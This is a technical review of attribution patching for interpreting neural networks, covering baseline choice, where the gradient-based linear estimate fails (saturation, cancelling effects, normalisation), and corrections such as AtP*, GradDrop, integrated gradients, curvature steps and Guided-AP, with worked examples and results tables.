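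Real models contain such constants. An attention head's weights over positions add up to 1, so a bias in the vectors it mixes contributes the same vector to its output on every prompt. One can count that vector as part of the head or move it into the bias of the whole attention layer. The choice doesn't change what the model computes, but it changes a·g for the head. Similarly, if one treats a bias as an extra activation that always equals 1, it is unclear whether the baseline for that entry should be 0, like the others, or 1.

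Mean baselines can also be inconsistent between successive layers. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its input is −2 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, the mean input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the mean output is 1. So when each layer is scored against its own mean, the two layers' scores account for different totals. Zero baselines can have the same problem, since a sigmoid unit turns an input of 0 into an output of 0.5. Counterfactual baselines avoid this mismatch because they all come from one actual run, in which each layer's values are computed from the previous layer's. This seems a good reason to prefer them whenever a suitable pair of prompts exists, and to report the dataset when a mean has to be used instead.

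### Matching the score to the replacement

If each baseline corresponds to its own experiment, a score computed with that baseline should predict the results of that experiment better than those of another. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an early hint of this. It scored the pixels of 1,000 images and then removed the highest-scoring ones. Scores computed against a blurred version of the image did especially well when the pixels were also removed by blurring.

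In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested this more directly on a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model is a recurrent network that estimates motion, with 64 cell types wired according to the fly's anatomy. These cell types form 604 classes of connections. Dhawan replaced the signal in each class in turn and measured the effect on the output, for two behaviours in each of ten trained copies of the model. This gave 20 complete lists of true effects for each type of replacement.

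The main replacement was the connection's average signal on six films of motion in other directions, never the film under test. The matched first-order score is the zero-based score minus the gradient times this average signal, which is the subtraction of b·g again. Dhawan then compared both scores with the true effects of the mean replacement:

| Measure of agreement | Zero-based score | Matched score |
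|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation over all 604 connections | 0.126 | 0.872 |
| AUROC for the true top 20 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| Share of the true top 20 in the score's own top 20 | 0.485 | 0.655 |

The zero-based score is almost useless by Spearman correlation, which compares two full rankings, but nearly as good as the matched score by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true top 20 outscores a randomly chosen one from the other 584, so it ignores the order within each group. It can also be high when many connections are misranked, because the second group is so much larger. The zero-based score's AUROC of 0.933 means that a connection from the true top 20 has, on average, about 39 of the other 584 ranked above it. With the matched score, the average is about 18.

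The two measures can diverge because a few connections have such large effects that they score highly against almost any baseline. For the rest, the zero-based score probably reflects the steady signal that a connection carries in every film. Replacing that signal with its average changes little, so the true effect is small, just as feature 1 had a large relevance against zero and a small one against the mean. The ranking changes even among the connections with the 100 largest true effects, where the correlation was 0.132 for the zero-based score and 0.783 for the matched one. Numerical noise can't explain the gap, since repeated measurements of the true effects gave rankings that correlated at 0.98 or better.

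The zero-based score predicted the true effects of removing each connection's signal well, with correlations of 0.900 and 0.886 for the two behaviours. But the true effects themselves depend on the baseline. The lists of the 20 connections with the largest true effects under zero, mean and counterfactual replacement had only about six connections in common. A better gradient estimate could not remove this difference, because the lists are based on measured effects rather than estimates.

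Dhawan also shows that a badly chosen mean can leak information. When the mean was taken over the film being tested, a search for small circuits seemed to succeed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those circuits contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The means had supplied the information about the film that the circuit was supposed to compute. In a language model, a mean over prompts that share the same answer could leak that answer in the same way.

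*FlyHack* is a single-author preprint about one architecture, which isn't a language model. One of the two behaviours also produces only a small signal in most of the ten copies. The arithmetic of b·g applies to language models too, but the size of the gap may be different in them.

### Evidence from language models

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, is the closest comparison. It scores edges against several baselines, keeps the highest-scoring edges and replaces all the others with counterfactual activations. Its CPR measure is the share of the logit difference that survives, averaged over circuits of different sizes. First-order scores computed with the counterfactual baseline had a higher CPR than those computed with the mean baseline in 9 of 11 combinations of model and task. With the mean baseline, 7 of the 11 CPR values were between 0.13 and 0.35, and Arora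 and colleagues put the value for a random ranking at about 0.25.

The mean-based scores still have some value. The benchmark's other measure, CMD, penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, and a perfect value is 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists values from 0.04 to 0.28 for mean-based scores in Llama 3.1. Because *MIB* always tests with counterfactual replacements, we can't tell from its results whether counterfactual baselines do better because they match the test or because they are better in general.

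Arora and colleagues tested zero replacements on the same benchmark and additional tasks. Gradient methods that had done well with counterfactual replacements did much worse. If the methods still used counterfactual baselines to compute their scores, this is the mismatch that *FlyHack* would predict. If they used zero baselines, the result suggests a different problem, which is that the gradient at the current activation poorly predicts the effect of setting that activation to zero.

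The most important heads may still be recognisable across baselines. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) studied a task in which models continue patterns such as AAABAAA. The researchers scored each head by patching its average output on intact prompts into corrupted ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect sizes from attribution patching and exact patching had a correlation of 0.983, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, so the researchers used attribution patching to score the other 16 models.

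Pinier and colleagues then set heads to zero, a different intervention from the one used to compute the scores. Across 17 models, zeroing the top-scoring 12.5% of heads reduced accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads. So the scores were still useful for identifying important heads despite the mismatched baseline. But it would be risky to treat a head's score as the size of the effect of zeroing it.

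A matched baseline doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used attribution patching to predict the effect of replacing components of a small transformer with their means. The baseline matched the experiment, but the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.05. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from the mean to the present activation, reached 0.98, though that figure is high almost by construction. Both methods used the same activations and baseline, so the near-zero correlation comes from using a single gradient.

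## Where the linear estimate fails

The gradient measures how M responds to small changes in the activation a. A patch can change the activation by a large amount, and the effect passes through several kinds of nonlinear function before it reaches the output, so the linear estimate can be wrong. Nanda counts five in a transformer: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the activation functions of MLP neurons, the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, the normalisation before each layer, and the final softmax. The most damaging failures are false negatives, in which an important component scores near zero.

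### Saturation

A function saturates where it becomes almost flat. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Let M = σ(x) and patch the input x:

| Move of x | Slope at the start | Predicted change in M | True change in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | 0.0025 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.105 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 6 to −6 | 0.0025 | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

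The curve is so flat at x = 6 that the linear estimate for a move of −8 is about 45 times too small. The estimate for the reverse move, from −2 to 6, is nearly right because the curve still has some slope at −2. A second set of scores, using the gradient from the other run, would therefore reveal the component. It wouldn't help with the move from 6 to −6, because the curve is flat at both ends. The last row has the opposite error, an overestimate, which only leads to one unnecessary exact patch.

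This curve appears in attention heads. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is exactly a sigmoid of its score, because the contributions of the other positions stay fixed. A head that gives 99.8% of its attention to one name matches the first row. The linear estimate is that changing that name's key has almost no effect, even if the corrupted key would cut the weight to 12%. Nanda expects fewer problems when a weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7, for example. The linear estimate of that change is 0.36, and the true change is 0.40.

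Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B. They used a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, replaced Barcelona with Beijing in the corrupted version, and compared each component's true rank with its estimated rank. The estimate ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys, and patching many of these shifted an attention weight a lot. Nanda had found good estimates for queries and keys on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so the failure depends on the model and the prompts.

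MLP neurons can saturate too, since their activation functions are nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. The simplest remedy is to score the neuron after its activation function instead of before it. The exact patch has the same effect either way, but the linear estimate no longer has to approximate the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 35.4% for neurons scored before the activation function and 6.2% for neurons scored after it.

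The metric itself can also saturate. If M is the log probability of a token that already has a probability of 99.8%, its slope with respect to that token's logit is only 0.002, so every component that affects M through that logit gets a small score. The logit difference does not saturate in this way.

### Recomputing attention for queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues call their corrected version of attribution patching AtP*. Its first repair handles saturated attention. It computes the step right after the patch, the softmax, exactly, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards:

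estimated effect = (weights with the patched query or key − present weights)·(gradient of M with respect to the weights)

Suppose each unit of attention to a name adds 4 to M, and the other weights don't matter. When the attention score moves from 6 to −2, plain attribution patching gives an estimated change in M of 4 × (−0.02) = −0.08. The repaired estimate is 4 × (−0.88) ≈ −3.5, which is exact if M is linear in the weights.

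Queries are easy to handle because each one affects only the attention weights at its own position. Combining the corrupted run's queries with the clean run's keys therefore gives all the new weights in one attention computation. Keys are harder because each one affects the weights at every later position, and recomputing all the weights for each patched key takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score in a softmax leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patched key lowers the first to 0.2, the remaining 0.8 is still split 3 to 1, giving 0.6 and 0.2. With this shortcut, the time grows with the square of the prompt length, as it does for ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

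### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component's gradient combines its direct effect on M, through the term it adds to the residual stream, with its indirect effects through later layers. When these have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a small error in one can bring the estimated total close to zero.

Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, so its true effect is 0.5. The gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 11%, as −4.995, because the indirect route passes through more nonlinear functions. Since the two effects nearly cancel, the estimated total is 0.005, a hundredth of the true effect. In a component with a single route, an 11% error would hardly change the ranking.

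Later layers can produce opposing effects by compensating for a change in an earlier one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. This compensation can also make attribution patching overestimate a head's effect. Nanda points out that the compensation is strongly nonlinear, so it may cancel the head's effect over the full patch without cancelling it in the gradient. He counts this as an advantage, since the high score reveals a redundant head that exact patching would miss.

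The second repair in AtP*, called GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation. For each of the model's L layers in turn, it sets the gradient flowing back through that layer's output to zero, which removes every route through that layer. This gives L estimates for each component, which GradDrop combines as

score = (|estimate without layer 1| + … + |estimate without layer L|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In the example, suppose the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 5, dropping the component's own layer leaves 0, and each of the other 34 estimates is still 0.005. The score is 5.17/35, or about 0.15, which is 30 times the plain estimate but less than a third of the true effect. GradDrop therefore raises a component's rank without measuring its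 effect, which still requires an exact patch.

To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example. The median was 0.77 among the neurons in Pythia-12B with a direct connection to the output. The three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation can explain that miss only if two indirect routes opposed each other.

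### Residual streams and the first MLP layer

Nanda found that on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs of heads, attention layers and every MLP layer except the first. Its estimates were bad for the first MLP layer and for whole residual streams. Zhang and Wang later measured median errors of 5.1% for heads and 42.1% for residual streams in the same model, and 4.1% and 45.4% in Pythia-410M.

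Some estimates can be far off even when the median estimate is good. In Zhang and Wang's IOI test, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765 but an estimated effect of 0.174, which lowered its rank from 7th to 27th. They find that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations, whose patches are correspondingly large.

One reason the linear estimate fails on residual streams is normalisation. Before a layer reads the stream, GPT-2 rescales it to a fixed length. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the present vector is (1, 0), the patch replaces it with (0, 1), and M is the first entry minus the second. The true M goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2. But the gradient along the present vector is zero, because lengthening or shortening that vector makes no difference after rescaling.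 The estimate therefore includes the second entry's rise from 0 to 1 but not the first entry's fall from 1 to 0, and predicts a change of −1.

A zero baseline makes this worse. Replacing the final residual stream with zero moves it straight along its current vector, so (a − 0)·g is zero. The stream's estimated relevance is therefore zero, even though it fully determines the answer. Nanda expected patches near the end of the model to work almost perfectly, because so little computation remains, and was surprised that normalisation broke them.

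Normalisation usually causes little error in the estimate for small patches. The output of one head is usually nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, since two unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. Normalisation then acts as division by a constant, which the gradient handles correctly.

Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant in the backward pass. In the toy model, the estimate for (0, 1) is then (0, 1), which is exact because both vectors have length 1. Kramár and colleagues find that fixing the length gives a smaller error when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, except in some unusual cases, but often gives a larger error when they are close together. That makes it a plausible repair for whole residual streams but a poor default for heads and neurons, though the analysis covers only the toy model. A researcher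 can usually patch residual streams directly instead of estimating the effect. For example, patching the stream on entry to each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, at each of the 14 positions in the IOI prompt, takes only 168 runs.

Nanda has a different explanation for the first MLP layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. He thinks the first MLP compensates for this by producing a second, more useful representation of each token, which later layers use instead of the original. Its output would then take roughly one value per token. A straight line from the value for "John" to the value for "Mary" passes through points that correspond to no token, and there is little reason to expect M to change smoothly along it. The layer's output is also large relative to the stream, which contains little else at that stage. His interpretation concerns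 one model, so it may not apply to models that use separate matrices.

### What the two repairs cost and gain

GradDrop accounts for most of AtP*'s computation. For a model with L layers, it needs L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the implementation reuses intermediate results. With that reuse, Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, needs 18.5 backward passes, equivalent to about 37 forward passes. Plain attribution patching takes the equivalent of about 4 forward passes and the attention repair fewer than 2, so the full method takes about ten times as much computation as the plain one, though still far less than an exact sweep.

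Kramár and colleagues tested the repairs on the same four Pythia models as the search strategies. They used the city prompt, one IOI pair, a pair of unrelated passages, 120 IOI pairs and 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an". The metric was the negative log probability of the correct token. They again counted forward passes, and they present the gain mainly as curves rather than single numbers.

On the city prompt, recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement for heads, and GradDrop recovered the most important neurons that the plain method had missed. But GradDrop often does poorly on their summary measure of compute, because its extra passes come first and may find nothing new. The remaining misses were a small minority of the top components. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. They recommend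 full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only recomputing attention for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

All of these results come from inserting corrupted values into the clean run. In a smaller test on the IOI pairs, AtP* was notably worse at predicting the effects of restoring clean values, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. This gap matters because many researchers patch in that direction.

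### Bounding what the search missed

Neither repair guarantees a complete list, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check on the components outside the top K. The check reuses their random-set strategy, which estimates a component's effect as m₊ − m₋, where m₊ is the average effect of the sets that contain the component and m₋ is the average effect of the sets that don't.

The check then tests the hypothesis that the component has an effect of size θ or more. The test statistic is

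t = (θ − |m₊ − m₋|) / standard error of the difference

A large t means that the measurements would be unlikely if the component's effect were of size θ. The procedure finds the smallest θ that the test rejects for every component outside the top K. Suppose the component with the smallest t has a difference of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. At 99% confidence and with many samples, t must exceed about 2.33, so θ is 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.043. The researcher can claim with 99% confidence that no component outside the top K has an effect larger than that. More samples shrink the standard error and tighten the bound.

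The tests used K = 1,024. For one prompt pair with a large missed effect, the bound fell to the size of that effect fairly early and stayed there. The check takes relatively little compute over many prompt pairs, because each random set can use a different pair. But the stated confidence no longer holds if strong interactions bias the random-set estimates.

### The size of the error

Zhang and Wang, in June 2026, proposed a way to estimate the error for each component without an exact patch. Write δ = b − a for the patch. The true effect minus the estimate is

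error = ½δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, and δᵀHδ is the curvature of M in the direction of the patch. If H changes along the path from a to b at a rate of at most L₃ per unit of distance, the remainder is no larger than L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. Halving the patch therefore cuts this limit to an eighth.

L₃ isn't known in practice. Zhang and Wang estimated it by measuring the curvature at three points along each path, and the resulting limit held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The exceptions in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer.

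The second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, dominates the linear estimate's error for small patches, but it can fall far short of the full error under saturation. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −2, its output changes by −0.88. The linear estimate accounts for −0.02 of that change, the second-order term for −0.08, and the remainder for −0.78. The underestimated head in GPT-2 small is a milder case. Its estimate was short by 0.59, and the second-order term accounts for only 0.23 of that.

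### A reliability score

The second-order term is still useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |(b − a)·g|)

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. A score of 0.1 means the first omitted term is a tenth of the estimate, and a score near 1 means that term could double the estimate or cancel it. The sigmoid example scores about 4 and the head in layer 4 scores 1.32, so the score flags both estimates as unreliable, even though adding the second-order term doesn't correct either one. Differentiating g·δ once more gives Hδ without building the whole matrix H. The same quantity can also be used to correct the estimate.

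Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether it could identify bad estimates, those with a relative error above 50%. The AUC, the probability that a bad estimate scores higher than a sound one, was 0.70. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the bad ones (its recall), and 36% of those it flagged were bad (its precision). Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag about 400, 144 correctly and 256 wrongly, and miss 18 bad ones.

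An AUC of 0.70 is oddly low for a score with a threshold that catches 89% of the bad estimates and flags only 31% of the sound ones. Those rates would normally go with an AUC of about 0.8 or more. The lower figure is possible only if, among the flagged estimates, the false alarms tend to have higher scores than the real errors. This evidence suggests that the score works better as a cut-off than as a ranking. The share flagged also varies. Elsewhere, Zhang and Wang report that the same threshold flags 7% of components in the same model.

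Much of the weakness seems to come from very small patches. When Zhang and Wang split the components into four groups by patch size, the AUC was above 0.97 in the three groups with the largest patches for every model they tested. A researcher knows the size of δ before computing any score, so she can discount the flags on the smallest patches.

### Is AtP* only a local fix?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patch, and that AtP* falls short because it corrects only for curvature at the patched component. Their main evidence comes from MLP neurons, where they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function f with the curvature of M with respect to the neuron's input z. The curvature of M was 2 to 66 times that of f, and the correlation between the two was 0.04.

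This comparison doesn't separate the two sources. By the chain rule,

curvature of M = (slope of M with respect to f) × f″(z) + (curvature of M with respect to f) × f′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how strongly M depends on the neuron. If everything after the neuron is linear with a slope of 10, the curvature of M is ten times f″(z), although all of it originates in the neuron. If the slope also varies from neuron to neuron, the correlation can be close to zero. Their error measurements suggest that local curvature matters a great deal for neurons, since scoring them after the activation function removed most of the error in Pythia-2.8B even though the later layers were unchanged.

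The attention repair in AtP* is local in that it recomputes one step, the softmax, and treats the rest of the model as linear. It evaluates the softmax at its new value instead of relying on the curvature at the starting point, so it captures the whole change of −0.88 in the sigmoid example, where a second-order correction reaches −0.10. GradDrop, the other repair in AtP*, isn't local because it alters the gradient in every later layer.

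The 34% reduction in error that Zhang and Wang report for AtP* on heads doesn't settle the matter either, because they tested a different method from the AtP* of Kramár and colleagues. Their version, by their description, linearises the softmax in the backward pass and suppresses gradients from components that change their activation region. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the softmax exactly and drop whole layers one at a time, a step called GradDrop. Zhang and Wang list their version as using the same compute as plain attribution patching, whereas GradDrop alone needs many extra backward passes. They also tested it on head outputs, where the softmax repair for queries and keys doesn't apply.

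Their criticism holds in a narrower form. GradDrop removes some routes but treats the remaining ones as linear, and the attention repair treats everything after the softmax as linear. AtP* can still give a near-zero score to a patch to a head's output that pushes a later head out of saturation, because neither repair recomputes that later head.

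## Corrections from extra gradients or a few exact patches

Attribution patching misses saturation because it measures the slope at only one end of the patch. One remedy is to measure the slope at several points between a and b, and another is to add the curvature at the starting point. A more recent method patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the other components.

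### Averaging the gradient along the path

Move an activation in a straight line from the baseline b to its present value a, and let t be the fraction of the way it has travelled. Its value is then b + t(a − b), and by the chain rule M changes at the rate (a − b)·g(t), where g(t) is the gradient at that point. Adding up this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the whole change:

M(a) − M(b) = (a − b)·(average of g(t) along the path)

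This is the relevance formula with an average gradient in place of the gradient at a. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it as integrated gradients (IG), a way to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The method also works for internal activations.

Averaging the gradient over the path prevents a flat region at one end from hiding the effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1. If b is 0 and a is 2, the gradient at a is zero, so the plain score is zero even though the function has risen from 0 to 1. The slope averages ½ over the path, and 2 × ½ gives the correct change of 1.

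In practice, the average comes from a limited number of points. For the sigmoid input that moves from 6 to −2, divide the path into four equal segments and take the slope at the middle of each:

| Midpoint | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.111 |

Multiplying the average slope by the move of −8 gives −0.89, and the true change is −0.88. The single gradient at 6 gave −0.02. With so few points, their placement affects the estimate. Using the slopes at the start of each segment (6, 4, 2 and 0) instead would give −0.75.

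Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used ten points for the internal activations of a small model, Pythia-70M. Plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the model's first MLP layer and early residual stream, much as Nanda had found in GPT-2, and integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there.

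### Completeness

The dot product in the formula is a sum over entries, so each entry i of the activation gets its own score:

score of entry i = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of gᵢ along the path)

These scores add up to M(a) − M(b), a property called completeness. It covers only the coordinates that move along the path. If one head's output moves, the scores of its entries sum to the effect of patching that head, and if all the heads in a layer move, their scores sum to the effect of patching them all together. Checking this takes only two forward passes, one for M(a) and one for M(b). If the scores don't add up to the difference, the path needs more points.

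In the earlier example, M = a1·a2 + 2·a1, and a1 and a2 move from the corrupted values (1, 1) to the clean values (2, 3). Along the straight line between these points, the slope for a1 rises from 3 to 5 and averages 4, while the slope for a2 rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The integrated gradients scores are therefore 4 × 1 = 4 and 1.5 × 2 = 3, which sum to the true joint effect of 7. The gradient at the corrupted point gave scores of 3 and 2, which left out the interaction of 2. Integrated gradients splits that interaction equally between the two scores.

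Completeness doesn't show that each score is right, because the split depends on the path. If a1 moves first, the scores are 3 and 4, and if a2 moves first, they are 5 and 2. Both pairs sum to 7. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it gives equal scores to two variables that play identical roles and have identical values, and they argue that no other single path always does so.

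Averages over several paths can treat such variables equally too. Suppose the function is the smaller of x1 and x2, and (x1, x2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight line, x1 is always the smaller, so it gets the full score of 1. Changing one variable at a time and averaging over the two orders gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

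### One component at a time or all together

Patching a1 and a2 separately has effects of 3 and 2, which differ from the scores of 4 and 3 because moving both components together divides up their joint effect, including interactions. The isolated effect that a single exact patch measures can be estimated by integrating for one component at a time, moving a1 while a2 stays at 1, then moving a2 while a1 stays at 1.

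The joint version takes much less compute. With ten points, it needs ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of how many components it moves. Moving GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time would need 1,440 of each.

The joint version also finds components that single patches miss. If two heads with values a1 and a2 combine as an AND, a1·a2, or as an OR, a1 + a2 − a1·a2, the slope for each head averages ½ as both values move together from 0 to 1. Each head therefore scores ½ in both cases, whereas single patches in one direction give both heads zero in one of the two cases. The drawback is that the joint scores can't be used to distinguish AND from OR.

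Components in different layers can't all move along their own straight lines in the same run, because overwriting a later component cuts off the influence that an earlier one has through it. Marks and colleagues therefore process components together only if they don't depend on each other, and repeat the procedure at each depth. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, using ten points per layer would take 240 backward passes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG, a method for scoring edges that instead moves only the input embeddings and lets the later activations change as a result.

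Isolated integrated gradients are hard to justify for a whole head. With enough points, their total equals the result of an exact patch, which takes one forward pass. Ten forward and ten backward passes take about as much computation as 30 forward passes and give only an approximation. The extra computation is worthwhile only for dividing the head's effect among its entries. Zhang and Wang use the method mainly as an upper limit on the accuracy other corrections can reach.

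### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the first term that the linear estimate leaves out. With δ = b − a, the corrected estimate is

(b − a)·g + ½δᵀHδ

This takes two backward passes, one for g and a second for the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product.

One such step is often not enough. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −2, the corrected estimate is only −0.10, while the true change is −0.88. For the reverse move, from −2 to 6, the step makes the estimate worse. The linear estimate of 0.84 was close to the true 0.88, but the curve bends upwards so strongly at −2 that the correction raises the estimate to 3.40.

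Zhang and Wang therefore also propose a multi-step version, which follows the path in K equal pieces:

1. Set s = δ/K and start at a with a total of zero.
2. At the current point, compute the gradient g and the product Hs.
3. Add g·s + ½s·Hs to the total.
4. Move the activation by s and return to step 2, until it reaches b.

The error of each step is at most L₃‖δ/K‖³/6, so the total error over K steps is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter. Each step takes two backward passes.

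For the sigmoid, four steps give −0.95 and eight midpoint gradients give −0.88, each using eight backward passes. At least in this example, it is better to use the passes for more gradients than for second derivatives.

### Errors on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang test both versions on IOI, on factual recall, and on a "greater-than" task in which the model has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. M is the log probability of the correct token. They take the five heads with the largest true effects, average the absolute errors of their estimates, and divide by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error in percent for 8 of their 14 combinations of model and task:

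| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | IG, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
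| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |

Five steps remove more than 80% of the error on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 8% on factual recall in the same Llama model. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error on IOI. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches too large for a second-order expansion. The sigmoid's reverse move showed the same kind of overshoot.

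These figures are less favourable than the 72% to 90% reduction from a single step that Zhang and Wang report for attention heads in their summary. Only one of the 14 combinations, the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, shows a reduction that large. The range matches a different measurement, the median error over all heads, which fell from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 small. But that median mostly describes heads with small effects, and researchers usually care about the few with large effects.

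The single step does help with head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Attribution patching badly underestimated this head's effect on the IOI task, ranking it 27th when its true rank is 7th. The single step raises it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang compared five curvature steps with integrated gradients at ten backward passes per head. The difference was not statistically significant in seven of nine comparisons, including one on greater-than in GPT-2 small where the gap was almost ten points. The curvature steps did better in the other two, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points.

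GIM, which alters the backward pass through the softmax, did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations. Its developers designed it to find faithful circuits, but we can infer little from this result about how well it does that.

In the factual-recall rows, integrated gradients for one head at a time still have errors of 41% and 64%, even though they should converge to the exact patch effect. Five curvature steps leave almost the same errors. Since the two approximations agree with each other but not with the exact patches, the remaining error probably doesn't come from curvature. More points didn't help on IOI in Pythia-410M either, where the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. The estimates and the exact patches may have measured slightly different interventions.

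### What a curvature correction costs

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for a single curvature step. They also describe a procedure that uses less compute, which computes Hδ for all components at once and then takes each component's part. The two procedures give different results.

In the example with a1 and a2, M has no curvature in either variable alone, so the isolated corrections are zero and the plain estimates of 3 and 2 are exact. With δ = (1, 2), the joint product Hδ is (2, 1). Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of δ and halving gives a correction of 1 for both, so the estimates become 4 and 3. These are the joint integrated-gradient scores, but they are worse estimates of single patches than the uncorrected ones.

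Computing one component at a time avoids this, but then the correction takes longer than the exact patch it approximates. The correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes, at least five times as much computation as the single forward pass a patch needs. In later work on Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product in Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

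The same difficulty affects Zhang and Wang's claim that integrated gradients are infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more. They estimate that using ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But they ran five curvature steps on Llama-3.1-8B, which nominally require the same ten backward passes per head. If joint computation explains the difference, the curvature method should be compared with joint integrated gradients, which also require little compute.

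To save computation, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with a high reliability score. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, this kept 97% of the improvement with a reported 28% of the computation. But the score already contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has computed it for every component can add the single-step correction to every estimate with essentially no extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

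### Learning the error from exact patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, uses exact patches instead of second derivatives. Each patch gives a component's true effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, the same measurement can improve their estimates too.

On a single prompt, the errors within a layer often lean in one direction. The procedure for a layer of MLP neurons, with a budget of 256 exact patches, is:

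1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each group.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and take the median of their errors (true effect minus estimate).
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
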